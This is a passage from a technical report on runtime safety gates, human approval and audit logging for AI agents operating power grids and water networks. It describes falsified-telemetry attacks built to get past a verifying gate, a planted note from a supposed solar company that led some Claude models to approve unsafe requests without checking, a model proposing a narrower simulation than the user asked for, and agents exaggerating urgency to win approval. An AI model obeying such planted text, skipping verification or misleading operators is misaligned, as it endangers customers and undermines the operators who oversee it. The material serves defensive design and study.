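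In the *simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller runs the equipment while a simple monitor checks the state. If the state approaches a limit, the monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. Hill Road works this way, with level switches that take over from the agent when the tank falls to 400 cubic metres. The switch has to happen early enough for the simpler controller to keep the state within the limit. If the pumps took 10 minutes to start while customers drew 100 cubic metres an hour, the tank would lose about 17 cubic metres in that time. A handover at 310 cubic metres would therefore be too late to protect a fire reserve of 300.

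A *shield* is a set of rules that blocks or replaces a learned controller's unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) gives the example of a tank that must never run dry or overflow, with an inlet switch that may not change again until three time steps after its last change. The shield therefore has to check more than one step ahead. If the open inlet can add 100 cubic metres per step to a 1,000-cubic-metre tank, the shield has to forbid opening the inlet when the tank holds more than 700 cubic metres, because the inlet must then stay open for three steps. The researchers' software worked out the tank's shield in less than a second, and controllers trained with it found the best strategy much sooner than those trained without it.

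*Control barrier functions* tighten the restriction gradually. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive in safe states and require

h(t+1) ≥ (1 − α) h(t)

where α is the largest share of the margin that the controller may use up in one step. For the tank, h is the volume above 300 cubic metres. With hourly steps, an α of 0.2 and 400 cubic metres in the tank, h is 100 and may fall by at most 20 in the next hour. Customers draw 100, so the station must pump at least 80. At 900 cubic metres, h is 600 and may fall by 120, so the rule imposes nothing.

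A gate can also correct a command instead of refusing it. Researchers call this kind of gate a *safety layer*. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes how it moves a learned controller's chosen action into the safe region. The quickest way to calculate the correction assumes that the action breaks at most one limit at a time, which may not hold in complex networks, according to the review. Correction suits continuous quantities such as a battery's power, but a breaker can't open halfway, so the gate has to accept or refuse a command to switch it.

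### TwinGridShield's guarantee and its tests

Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside the encoded limits, under three assumptions:

- Every command passes through the gate.
- The equipment carries out only released commands.
- The twin exactly predicts every quantity that the limits refer to.

A utility can largely secure the first two with the gateways and locked cabinets described earlier. The third never holds exactly, because every rating and measurement has some error.

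He tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard small model with five generators and 20 lines and transformers. A program that chose commands at random stood in for the agent. In 500 trials that represented an agent under attack, it chose 421 unsafe commands. A format check stopped none of them, and a filter that looked for suspicious phrases in the agent's input let through 210. TwinGridShield stopped all of them and blocked no safe commands. Its typical delay was 0.18 milliseconds.

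The zero shows mainly that the program does what its author intended, as Rafy acknowledges. The same model decided which commands were unsafe and which ones to release, so the two could hardly disagree. His second experiment is more informative because it gave the real grid different values from those in the twin. The table shows the share of unsafe commands that the gate then accepted:

| Size of the error | Loads wrong by up to this much, in either direction | All line ratings lower than in the twin |
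|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 10.2% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 30.1% |

Errors in the loads partly cancel out, since one town draws more than expected and the next one less, but overstated ratings all make the gate approve too much. If the records give a line 100 megawatts and it can carry only 80, the gate will approve a flow of 90. A utility could prevent this error by having the gate test against 80 per cent of every recorded rating. But if the records were right, the gate would refuse safe commands that loaded a line to between 80 and 100 per cent of its rating.

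The encoded limits also leave out N−1 security. The gate would therefore approve the plain dispatch from the earlier example, with 90 megawatts on each of the two parallel lines. To catch this, the gate would have to repeat its calculation for the loss of each element. On the 14-bus model, that means up to 20 more calculations, which would take a few milliseconds in total. A large grid would need much more computing, so its gate might have to check only the most dangerous losses.

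### What happens between the old state and the new one

TwinGridShield and the software of Lin and colleagues both predict the state after the grid has settled. Mashima and colleagues show that this can miss a danger. They disconnected one generator in a 37-node model. In the final state, the most heavily loaded line was at 81 per cent of its rating and every voltage was acceptable, so a check of that state would approve the command. But a simulation of the seconds before the grid settled showed the frequency falling from 60 to 58.62 hertz and staying below 59 for more than seven seconds. That is well below the level at which North American grids start to cut off customers.

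Simulating 30 seconds of the grid's behaviour took 0.86 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. The researchers propose to hold each command at the substation for about a second while a central server runs the simulation. That delay is usually acceptable for a planned switching operation. Protection relays have to act faster, but they don't go through this check.

Commands that arrive close together need to be tested jointly, like those sent to the two pumping stations on one main. Mashima and colleagues simulate the second command twice, once as if the checker had approved the first and once as if it hadn't, then use the result that matches the checker's actual decision. The number of simulations doubles with each additional command, so a third command needs four and an eleventh needs 1,024. They therefore treat an unusual burst of commands as a reason to alert operators.

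The checker collects its own data on the grid, because an attacker may control the main SCADA computer. It gets this data from the messages between that computer and the substations, so it still depends on the measurements being true.

### When the agent and the gate share a false picture

A gate usually relies on the same state estimate, network records and equipment settings as the agent. If those are wrong, the agent proposes a dangerous command and the gate approves it for the same reason. Xia (2026) calls this shared-evidence failure in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*. She points out that Simplex architectures and shields are also exposed to it, because both assume that the monitor receives the true state.

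Xia's tests use the IEEE 123-bus feeder, a standard model of a local distribution network, with 26 solar installations added. The owners of a few installations ask the operator to raise their export caps, and the question is whether the extra power would push the voltage above the limit of 105 per cent of nominal, or 252 volts on a 240-volt supply. One computer model stands in for the real grid, and neither the agent nor the gate can inspect it. A second model, built from the operator's records, serves as the twin. The test is deliberately hard, because all 1,654 requests would bring the highest voltage close to the limit, to between about 249.6 and 255.6 volts.

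With unfalsified data, the ordinary gate approved 3 per cent of the unsafe requests and refused 3 per cent of the safe ones. Xia then falsified the telemetry from the solar installations. The gate approved 95 per cent of 147 unsafe requests, although it would have refused 99 per cent of them without the false data. The gate had a bad-data test, which looks for measurements that contradict one another, but a distribution network has few sensors, so few other measurements could contradict the solar readings.

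### Testing the claim with independent meters

Xia's alternative, *evidence-independent verification*, starts with the ordinary check. If the request passes, the gate reads a few smart meters at customers' and solar connections, which send their data by a separate route. It chooses the points where the twin predicts the largest voltage rise, then requires at each of them

yⱼ + Δv̂ⱼ ≤ V_max + τ

where yⱼ is the meter's reading at point j, Δv̂ⱼ is the rise the twin predicts there, V_max is the voltage limit, and τ is an optional tolerance, which Xia set to zero in the main test.

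Suppose the state estimate puts a house at 246 volts and the twin predicts that a command will raise this by 4 volts. The ordinary gate calculates 250 volts, which is below the 252-volt limit, and approves the command. But the meter at the house reads 249.5 volts. The new gate adds the predicted 4 volts to that reading, gets 253.5, and rejects the command.

A meter error can still let a breach through, but only a small one. If the meter reads 0.7 volts too low and the twin underestimates the rise by 0.2 volts, the true voltage after an approved request can be at most 252.9 volts. This bound applies only to points with a meter reading, so the choice of points matters. When the gate chose them by estimated voltage, which the false data could influence, its unsafe approvals rose from about 3 to 15 per cent.

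The results for different gates were:

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, with false data | Safe requests refused, with honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Twin and bad-data test | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a margin of 0.5% (1.2 volts) | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a margin of 1% (2.4 volts) | 22% | 100% |
| Formula applied to new readings from the solar telemetry | 82% | 18% |
| Independent meters, only compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
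| Formula applied to independent meters, plus a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

The 3.1 per cent comes from a fairly small sample, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 7.3 per cent. None of the approved requests exceeded the limit by more than 0.5 per cent.

The same meters are much less useful if the operator only adds them to the state estimate. The estimate combines the four true readings with many false ones, so in the typical case the added meters removed only 16 per cent of the error. With both methods set to refuse about 10 per cent of safe requests, the estimate with added meters approved 32 per cent of unsafe requests and the direct check approved 8 per cent. Giving the solar telemetry very little weight works nearly as well as the direct check, and better if only one company's data is false, but the operator has to suspect that source in advance.

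### The cost of refusing safe commands

The 22 per cent refusal rate for safe requests comes from a test in which every safe request lay within 1 per cent of the limit. Before Xia added the trial step, the gate refused 56 per cent of safe requests within 0.25 per cent of the limit and 1 per cent of those between 0.75 and 1 per cent below it. If an agent sent 1,000 safe requests a day and 50 were within 1 per cent of the limit, the gate would refuse about 11 of those 50. If all 1,000 were that close, operators would have 220 refusals to deal with.

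The harm done by a refusal depends on the command. Holding back 500 kilowatts of solar power for four hours loses 2 megawatt-hours, worth about 100 euros at 50 euros per megawatt-hour, which is much less than the cost of damaged appliances on a whole street. Refusing to reconnect a line during an emergency could prolong a blackout, so a utility might reasonably tolerate a higher rate of false refusals at the first gate than at the second.

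Adding meters makes the gate approve fewer unsafe requests but refuse more safe ones. Under attack, it approved 19 per cent of unsafe requests with one meter, about 3 per cent with four, and 0.2 per cent with sixteen. Its refusals of safe requests rose from 11 per cent with one meter to 37 per cent with sixteen, because each extra meter is another chance for a reading that is slightly too high. More accurate meters reduce both kinds of mistake. When Xia reduced the meters' fixed error from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent, unsafe approvals fell from 4.0 to 1.4 per cent and false refusals from 36 to 9 per cent, again without the trial step.

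Reading smart meters on demand takes minutes, so Xia suggests reserving the check for requests that the twin places near the limit. The utility would have to define "near" broadly, since false data can also make a dangerous request look well within the limit.

### Attacks aimed at the gate

The 3.1 per cent applies to attacks designed to get past the ordinary gate. Xia also developed attacks against each gate and tested them on new cases. Her own gate approved 87 per cent of unsafe requests under the attacks designed for it. Its meter readings were independent, but it still calculated the predicted rise partly from the solar telemetry, which the attacker had falsified. She changed the calculation to start from the export caps the operator had set, and the figure fell to 20 per cent. The gate that used a state estimate with added meters approved 78 per cent under attacks designed for it.

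So one request in five still got through, though most of the breaches were slight. The repaired gate approved 1.7 per cent of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5 per cent. The simulated attacker knew how the gate worked but chose from only 18 prepared attacks per case, and a real attacker might find a more effective one. A utility should therefore trace every input to the calculation, including those to the twin, to its source.

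### Errors in the network's own records

Honest mistakes in a utility's records are harder for this gate to catch than false telemetry. Distribution lines usually have three live wires, called phases, and utilities don't always know which one a house or solar installation is on. When one installation was recorded on the wrong phase, the ordinary gate approved 42 per cent of unsafe requests. Independent meters help less with these mistakes because the list matching meters to phases comes from the same records.

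Xia's gate therefore adds the trial step, in which it applies half or a quarter of the requested change and compares the measured voltage rise with the predicted one. If half the change should raise the voltage by 2 volts and the meters show 3, the model is wrong and the gate refuses the rest. When the records listed the wrong phase, the formula alone reduced unsafe approvals from 42 to 28 per cent, and adding the trial step reduced them to 12 per cent. The step adds almost no protection against false telemetry, because the network responds as the twin predicts.

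Large errors in the records were easier to find. When a switch was in a different position from the one recorded, the bad-data test stopped every request, safe or unsafe. An agent behind such a gate can't do its work until someone corrects the records.

### Claude models with the checker as a tool

The gate treats every proposal the same way, whether it comes from an optimiser or a language model. In November 2026 Xia also tested whether language models would check their evidence when there was no gate, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The models could run the twin, read independent meters and try part of a request before deciding.

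The models were more careful than Xia had expected. They read the meters in 89 to 100 per cent of cases, and none of their decisions caused a breach across 174 unsafe requests with false telemetry. A scripted agent that trusted the estimate caused a breach every time. But because the models were so cautious, they released only 68 to 76 per cent of the power that was safe to release, while the scripted agent behind Xia's gate released 96 per cent.

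Some models could also be persuaded not to check properly. Xia inserted a note, supposedly from the company that manages the solar installations, saying that verification wasn't required. Haiku then approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter, Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. Written instructions on how to check didn't reliably prevent breaches when the records contained errors. When a phase label was wrong, the instructions reduced Haiku's breaches from four to one in 23 unsafe requests, but Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from none to two. These numbers are too small to rank the models. When Xia applied her gate to the decisions made without instructions, it prevented seven breaches across the three models and caused none.

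In another experiment, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate's own checker as a tool. In half the runs its use was voluntary, and in the other half the grid carried out only requests that the checker had approved. Haiku used the checker in 93 per cent of the voluntary runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory didn't reduce breaches. Haiku had 10 breaches in 164 unsafe cases with voluntary use and 12 with compulsory use, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. Chance could easily explain these differences. Nearly all the breaches were requests that the checker had wrongly approved. Compulsory use also cut the safe power released by 5 percentage points for Haiku and 2 for Sonnet.

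A scripted agent that never called the checker caused 72 breaches when checking was voluntary and none when it was compulsory, though in the compulsory case it also released no power. The case for compulsory checking therefore rests on the risk that an agent is careless or manipulated, which a utility can't know in advance. These results come from one simulated feeder and one family of models, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the models' checks.

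### Water networks

There appears to be no published test of an equivalent gate for drinking water, which would run each pump or valve command through a hydraulic and water-quality model before releasing it. Such models do exist. In Autodesk's *SA Water is advancing their digital maturity with live water network modelling* (2026), the South Australian utility describes copying its live network model to test scenarios offline. AWWA's *Digital Twins* says that operators use such models to test responses to fires, pipe breaks and power cuts. In both cases, people run the model and decide what to do with the result.

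Research on water agents mostly uses weaker checks. In *From Rule-based to Agentic* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled seven sewer pumps in a simulated Chinese city during ten storms. Flooding and sewer overflows were 69 to 91 per cent lower than under the existing control rules. A guardrail checks each action's timing and whether it follows written operating rules, and reverts to the existing control if either check fails. An action that passes both checks could still overload a downstream sewer.

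In *WaterAdmin* (Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a language model forecasts demand and a learned controller sets the pumps and valves of a test network simulated in EPANET, a widely used hydraulic simulator. The controller was penalised in training for breaking pressure limits, but the best version still had a violation rate of 15 per cent for the minimum pressure and 8 per cent for the maximum. Simple rules had rates of 3 per cent and 93 per cent respectively. The researchers could have run each command through EPANET first and refused any that broke a limit.

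Of the methods tested for water supply, the one by Yang and colleagues is closest to a gate. It keeps a neural network's accumulated risk within a fixed multiple of a trusted controller's, using a formula for risk instead of a model of the pipes. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes something closer to a full gate, for industrial plants. After a fault, language-model agents propose a recovery plan, and software simulates it and checks it against interlocks and operating limits before any equipment moves. If the plan fails, the agent tries again, and a safety system takes over if time runs out. Vyas and colleagues tested this in simulation, on a mixing unit and a chemical reactor. A gate should limit the number of attempts, because each one gives the agent another chance to find a plan that looks safe in the simulation but would be unsafe in the real plant.

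Suppose one of those two pumping stations is already drawing 100 litres a second when the other asks for the same. A hydraulic gate would predict a pressure of 10 metres of water, below the minimum of 20, and refuse. It could offer 70 litres a second instead, which would leave

50 − 10 × (170/100)² ≈ 21 metres

where 50 is the pressure with no flow and 10 is the loss at 100 litres a second.

That offer is safe only if the model is right. If someone has left a valve half closed and the friction is twice the value inferred from the records, the main is already at 30 metres when the twin predicts 40. Xia's approach would apply here too. The gate would start from the 30 metres measured by an independent pressure gauge, subtract the further 19-metre drop that the twin predicts, get 11 metres, and withdraw the offer.

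Fast changes in flow need a dynamic model. EPANET calculates a series of steady states, and *Stability and Controllability Margins of Water Network Hydraulics* (2026) predicts that EPANET's results will differ from a dynamic model's when a large pump trips or a valve on a trunk main closes quickly. A gate that uses only EPANET could therefore approve a valve closure that bursts the pipe.

Chlorine is harder because the gate has to predict days ahead. Suppose the minimum at the edge of town is 0.25 milligrams per litre, the water takes two days to get there, and the agent wants to cut the dose from 1.0 to 0.8. With a decay rate of 0.5 a day, 0.29 is left and the gate approves. If warm weather has raised the rate to 0.6, only 0.24 is left, and no measurement will show this until two days after the command. *Quality-Aware Hydraulic Control in Drinking Water Networks via Controllability Proxies*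 (2024) includes chlorine in the planning of pump schedules, in simulation, so the calculation is feasible. A gate would need a margin for error in the decay rate, and it would have to account for earlier dose changes still in the pipes.

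## Human approval and supervision in the control room

A runtime gate can only apply the limits someone has given it. A repair crew's call to say it is running late won't make the gate block an agent from energising the line. Utilities therefore also need people to oversee their agents. An operator can approve each action before it happens, watch the agent and veto what looks wrong, or set limits in advance and review the results later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the common names for these arrangements: human in the loop, on the loop and over the loop.

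| | Approve each action | Supervise with a veto | Set limits in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody responds | The command waits | The command goes ahead | The agent carries on within its limits |
| Time needed | A full review for every command | Enough to notice and object before harm is done | Hours or days of study, repeated when the network changes |
| Information needed | The effect of this command and the alternatives to it | A signal that separates a bad action from an unusual one | Forecasts, worst cases and a record of past actions |
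| Typical failure | Approval without reading | A warning that nobody notices | One wrong limit affects every command |

If the operator is on the phone, a command that needs approval is delayed, while a command subject only to a veto goes ahead when its waiting period ends. A veto therefore suits actions that start slowly or that operators can undo, such as a change to a tank level. The waiting period has to be longer than the time operators need to notice the proposal and decide. If an agent announces 40 commands an hour and each waits five minutes, three or four are pending at any moment.

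Setting limits in advance lets engineers think them through at a quieter time. An engineer might spend two days working out the range of tank levels for Hill Road, and the agent can then start and stop pumps for months without asking anyone. But reviewers look at totals rather than single commands, so they may discover individual cases of harm late.

The time available also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, watched operators at TenneT, the Dutch and German transmission company, as they explained their decisions aloud. A day ahead, the operators had time to compare plans, but the forecasts were uncertain. Close to real time, they knew what the problem was but had little time to solve it. In one of the paper's proposed designs, the operator approves a plan hours ahead,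 and the software keeps testing it against new forecasts and alerts her when the plan's limits are exceeded.

### Forty proposals an hour

If an agent sends 40 proposals an hour, an operator who does nothing else has 90 seconds to review each one. If other work takes up half her time, she has 45 seconds. CAISO's outage reviews take about three and a half minutes each, and at that pace 40 proposals an hour would occupy more than two people full-time.

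Even 90 seconds is too generous, because proposals don't arrive at regular intervals. If arrivals and review times both vary at random, the average wait before a review starts is

W = sρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average review time and ρ is the share of the hour that reviews take up. With 60-second reviews, ρ is two-thirds and a proposal waits two minutes. With 80-second reviews, ρ is eight-ninths and the wait is nearly 11 minutes. At 90 seconds the queue keeps growing. An operator who wants to clear it has to review faster, and the quickest review is a click on "approve".

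Emergencies make this worse because the agent will probably propose more actions while alarms are also arriving. *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, a set of slides by Kroposki from a US national laboratory, gives 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, as an example of an alarm flood.

### What experiments with operators have found

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output and discount evidence against it. An operator may act on bad advice, or overlook a problem because the software raised no alarm. Few controlled studies have measured how often this happens in grid and water-network control rooms.

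TenneT has tested GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to reach a transmission control room. It suggests ways to relieve overloaded lines up to 24 hours ahead, and operators make every decision and carry it out themselves. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with all eight GridOptions users, run as part of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI in critical infrastructure. The operators worked through 11 small tasks and scored 90 out of 100 for completing them. Four needed no help, and nobody failed a task. Their trust in AI tools averaged 69.

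Three of the operators also rated their workload, and the result was 0 out of 100. This is weak evidence that the tool saves effort, because the researchers had chosen two of the three for their excellent results and had no comparison group working without the tool. More importantly, none of the tasks included a poor recommendation from the AI, so the test shows that operators can use GridOptions but not whether they would notice its mistakes. According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, AI4REALNET's wider evaluation plan includes simulated cyberattacks and failures as well as measurements of workload and trust.

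The best comparison between groups comes from a simulated formaldehyde plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, and analysed the results of 87. In the hardest scenario, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to spend 18 minutes keeping the reactor from overheating. A group whose screens filtered out less important alarms made significantly fewer errors than a group with the full list (p = 0.034), although its settings were less accurate. In two easier scenarios without an alarm flood, the error rates didn't differ significantly. The results suggest that filtering alarms helps most when operators are busiest, but the finding needs repeating because the researchers made 31 comparisons between these two groups, and one or two would look significant by chance alone.

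*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) found that AI advice improved operators' performance and reduced their mental workload. But operators could become less aware of the plant's condition as they came to depend on the advice. These operators may handle ordinary faults faster but be less prepared for one that the software misdiagnoses.

Loss of skill is harder to measure, because it develops over months, while a simulator session lasts hours at most. None of these experiments shows how well an operator can run a network by hand after a year of approving an agent's proposals. A utility could collect this evidence by timing operators on the same manual exercise before it introduces an agent and every few months afterwards.

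### Evidence from other fields

Findings from outside the control room differ on how strong automation bias is, partly because the studies test different people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the answer. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) similarly found that cadets at the US Military Academy were less prone to it than the general public, and suggests that training may help. Grid operators are trained experts, so results from online participants probably overstate operators' bias.

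Expertise may not protect operators from over-reliance equally well in every situation. In experiments with lay users, Zhang found that people relied too much on AI recommendations particularly when decisions were hard and after repeated use. Operators who approve an agent's proposals every day use it repeatedly, and their judgement is needed most on the hard proposals.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier research disagrees on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task. But the 90-second calculation doesn't rely on this effect. If checking a switching order takes five minutes, an operator with 90 seconds can't check it properly, regardless of how much she trusts the software.

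### How software enforces an approval

A rule that an agent must ask first is only useful if the agent can't act without an answer. The control layer that Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos built for the Greek grid model includes such a rule. The language models had nine tools, three of which needed approval. An approval goes like this:

1. The model proposes a tool and its arguments, such as a simulation of the loss of a particular line.
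2. The layer checks that the proposal is valid, holds it back and creates an approval token. The token works only for this user, session, tool and set of arguments.
3. The operator confirms on a separate prompt in the dashboard. Typing "yes" in the chat has no effect.
4. The layer marks the token as used, runs exactly what the operator approved, and records the approval and the action as separate events.

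Because the token contains the arguments, an agent approved to set a tank to 3.6 metres can't use the token to set it to 3.9. A second attempt with the same token fails, even if it arrives at the same moment as the first. Unused tokens expire after a set time, five minutes by default.

An approval's expiry matters because conditions change. Suppose two parallel lines carry 94 megawatts between them, and an operator approves opening one for maintenance. The remaining line has a normal rating of 100 megawatts. If demand rises by a megawatt a minute, it would carry 99 megawatts after five minutes but 104 after ten, which exceeds its rating. The gate should also repeat its physical check just before it releases a command to real equipment.

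Of the 1,416 test runs, 180 involved an action that needed approval, and none of those actions ran without it. Mylonas and colleagues then gave one of the four models the same tools without the control layer, and all 45 runs that should have needed approval went ahead without it. The result was the same when they switched off only the approval step. The control layer, rather than the model, had therefore prevented unapproved actions. Enforcement took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, so nearly all the delay in such a system comes from the language model and the person giving approval.

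These results don't measure whether people approve proposals wisely, because the test program acted as the operator and approved the proposals automatically. The three tools were also fairly harmless. One simulated the loss of lines and the other two started forecasts, so none could switch equipment.

In 3 of 60 ordinary approval runs in the main test, the user asked the model to simulate the loss of two lines, but it proposed simulating the loss of only one. These runs still complied with the approval rule, because the layer compares the action with the approval and not with what the user originally wanted. A hurried operator could approve the one-line simulation, get a reassuring result and conclude that the grid would survive losing both lines.

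The models also made mistakes in actions that needed no approval. In 11 of 310 runs on ordinary analysis tasks, the main model chose the wrong data or arguments, such as data for the hour before or after the one requested. At 40 proposals an hour, the same error rate would leave the operator one or two errors to catch every hour. Mylonas and colleagues display the source and time next to each result so that operators can spot such errors. Their next study will test whether operators in a simulated control room actually spot them.

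### Should a person approve every change?

Some engineers argue that a person should approve every change to equipment, because operators have context that no limit covers and can question a command that is permitted but strange. Mylonas and colleagues take this position for their system, noting that certified operators make switching decisions in control rooms today and that European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI.

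There is some evidence that human reviewers add protection. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked legal requirements with the help of an AI's recommendations. They caught most of the wrong recommendations but accepted some, and people and AI together generally did better than either alone. However, legal reviewers can reread a document, while the state of a grid may change before an operator finishes checking.

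The opposing view is that approval turns into a formality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that people rubber-stamp actions when there are too many to review, and that nobody can approve each action of an agent that works through a long task. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), by Marot, Rozier and colleagues at the French transmission company RTE, had already concluded that the existing way of supervising grids can't keep up with the growing amount of information and coordination. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that a person's judgement can weaken even while they keep formal authority over the decision. On this view, a utility protects its network better by putting effort into good limits on the agent than into approvals, because limits work equally well at any hour.

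The claim about long tasks is too broad for a control room. An agent may take fifty steps to read measurements and run simulations before it proposes one switching order, and only that order changes the state of the equipment. But the argument about volume is sound for pump starts and battery setpoints, because an agent could issue hundreds of these commands a day.

An operator's approval is worth most when she can get information that the gate lacks, for example by phoning the substation or reading a separate meter. Suppose a gate misses one dangerous command in 20 and an operator misses one in five. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous command in 100 gets past both. But if the gate's mistakes come from false telemetry that the operator's screen also displays, she will probably approve those commands too, and nearly one dangerous command in 20 will still get through.

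For pump starts, well-set limits protect better than approval requests, which mainly use up operators' attention. A switching order needs both approval and limits, because the limits may omit something important. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly recommends layering forms of oversight according to the stakes. European law obliges providers of high-risk AI to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains, but awareness doesn't give them more time for each decision.

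A utility can base the number of approval requests an agent may send on the time operators have to review them. If an operator can spare 20 minutes an hour and a proper review takes five, the agent may send four requests an hour. If it needs to send more, the utility can hire another reviewer, narrow the agent's job or replace some approvals with limits on what the agent may do.

Combining requests also helps. An operator could approve one overnight pump schedule, along with the lowest tank level it should produce, instead of approving each pump start. The operator could miss one bad command among thirty good ones, so the request should begin with the worst predicted moment of the night rather than a list of starts.

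### What an approval request should show

Kroposki's slides include an alarm assistant that reports falling frequency and prompts the operator with "Redispatch AGC? Y/N", where AGC stands for automatic generation control. The assistant also explains why an emergency may be coming and finds the relevant procedure. But the prompt doesn't specify which plants would change output, by how much, or what would happen if the operator chose "N". She would have to look that up or trust the software.

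A better request gives her enough to disagree with it. Take the city that needs 180 megawatts, and suppose it imports 130 of them over the two parallel lines and gets 50 from a local plant. Each line may carry 110 megawatts in an emergency, so the loss of one would overload the other. The agent's request to raise local output could look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | Raise the local plant from 50 to 80 megawatts for two hours |
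| Predicted effect | If one line trips, the other carries 100 megawatts instead of 130 |
| Margin left | 10 megawatts below the emergency rating |
| Extra cost | €600 an hour |
| Main alternative | Raise the plant to 70 megawatts for €400 an hour, which leaves no margin |
| Cost of waiting | The plant needs 10 minutes to respond; until then, a trip would overload the other line by 20 megawatts |
| Evidence | Line flows measured at 17:52, with the demand forecast from 17:45 |
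| If nobody answers | The request expires at 17:58 and an alarm goes to the shift manager |

The *predicted effect* should describe the network after the command, including how it would look if the failure that matters most then occurred. "Flow falls from 65 to 50 megawatts per line" would be true but would omit the reason for acting. The *margin* lets the operator compare the result with errors she knows about. If the demand forecast is often wrong by 15 megawatts, a margin of 10 is too small, and she can ask for more local power.

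Operators can more easily reject the plan an agent recommends when they have alternatives. Viebahn and colleagues explain that GridOptions offers several plans, with evidence for and against each, to reduce both blind acceptance and blind rejection. The design is sensible, though their study didn't test whether it has that effect. The list should include doing nothing, and it should be short, because an operator doesn't have time to compare ten plans.

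The *cost of waiting* shows whether the operator has time to investigate. In this case the danger is immediate but depends on a line tripping, so she might accept the plan now and refine it later. For a request to cut a chlorine dose, waiting an hour usually costs a few euros, so she should phone the laboratory first if she wants to. An agent could exaggerate urgency to get a request approved, particularly if someone has manipulated it, so the figure should come from the network twin and not from the agent's text.

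Utilities should design approval buttons as carefully as they choose the numbers shown beside them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If "approve" takes one click and "reject" opens a form with five compulsory fields, a utility should expect more approvals. Changing a proposed 80 megawatts to 85 should be as easy as accepting 80, and the operator can explain a rejection after the urgent work is over.

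A little extra effort before approval may be useful for a few severe actions. Researchers call interface features that make people think before they accept advice *cognitive forcing functions*. For example, the interface could require the operator to predict which line would be most heavily loaded after a switching order before it shows the agent's answer. This step would be excessive for a pump start, and an operator who faced it 40 times an hour would soon look for a way around it.

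### Testing whether approval catches mistakes

An approval rate of 99 per cent could mean that the agent is nearly always right or that operators approve its requests without reading them. Review times can help show which. If operators approve a complicated switching order after four seconds, they probably haven't checked it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* describes a more direct measure, which counts the cases where a person first reached the right answer and then changed it after seeing the software's wrong one. In a training simulator, a utility could ask operators for their own decision before showing them the agent's. If they were right in 36 cases where the agent was wrong, and switched to its answer in nine, the agent misled them in a quarter of those cases.

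The utility can also plant bad proposals among real ones, with the gate set to block them whatever the operator decides. By the formula used earlier for test runs, operators who catch 50 planted errors in a row could still be missing up to 6 per cent of similar ones. The utility should tell operators that it does this, and should stop during emergencies, when each extra request takes time from a real one. Planting one error per shift also gives an operator a reason to read every request. If she reviews 20 real proposals a shift and one in 1,000 is dangerous, she will encounter a dangerous one only about once in 50 shifts.

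## Audit logs that can show what an agent did and why

A utility can learn from an agent's mistakes only if it has kept a record of them. Most control systems already log commands, but an entry such as "02:10, P-102, start" shows only that someone or something ordered a pump to start. It leaves out what the agent had measured, which limits applied, and whether it gave cheap electricity priority over the tank level. An audit log has to contain enough information for an outsider to work through the decision again, even if they don't trust the utility.

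### One record for one pump start

At Hill Road, the scheduler started pump P-102 at 02:10. A full record of that command could look like this:

| Item | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements and sources | Level sensors A and B: 620 and 612 m³ at 02:09:58; electricity €0.10 per kWh, from the tariff file; forecast demand 100 m³ an hour | Gate, from its own copy of the data |
| Agent | Pump scheduler 4.2, with its fingerprint | Gate |
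| Objective | Electricity cost, plus €2 per pump start, plus €0.10 for each m³ by which the day's lowest volume is below 600 | Agent |
| Mandate | Hill Road mandate, with its number and expiry; token valid from 02:00 to 02:15 | Gate |
| Proposal | Start P-102 now; next-best plan, start it at 03:00 | Agent |
| Gate result | Passed at 02:10:01; fifth of six starts in 24 hours | Gate |
| Approval | Not required under this mandate | Gate |
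| Command | Start P-102, serial number 48,211, with the agent's signature | Gate |
| Acknowledgement | Accepted at 02:10:02 | Pump controller |
| Physical outcome | Motor current 68 amps at 02:10:06; flow 100 m³ an hour by 02:11 | Separate power and flow meters |

The log must contain the exact readings that the agent used. Many utilities keep measurements in a historian, a database that saves space by ignoring small changes. If the historian stored a new tank level only after a change of 10 cubic metres, an auditor would replay the decision with a slightly different level and might get a different decision.

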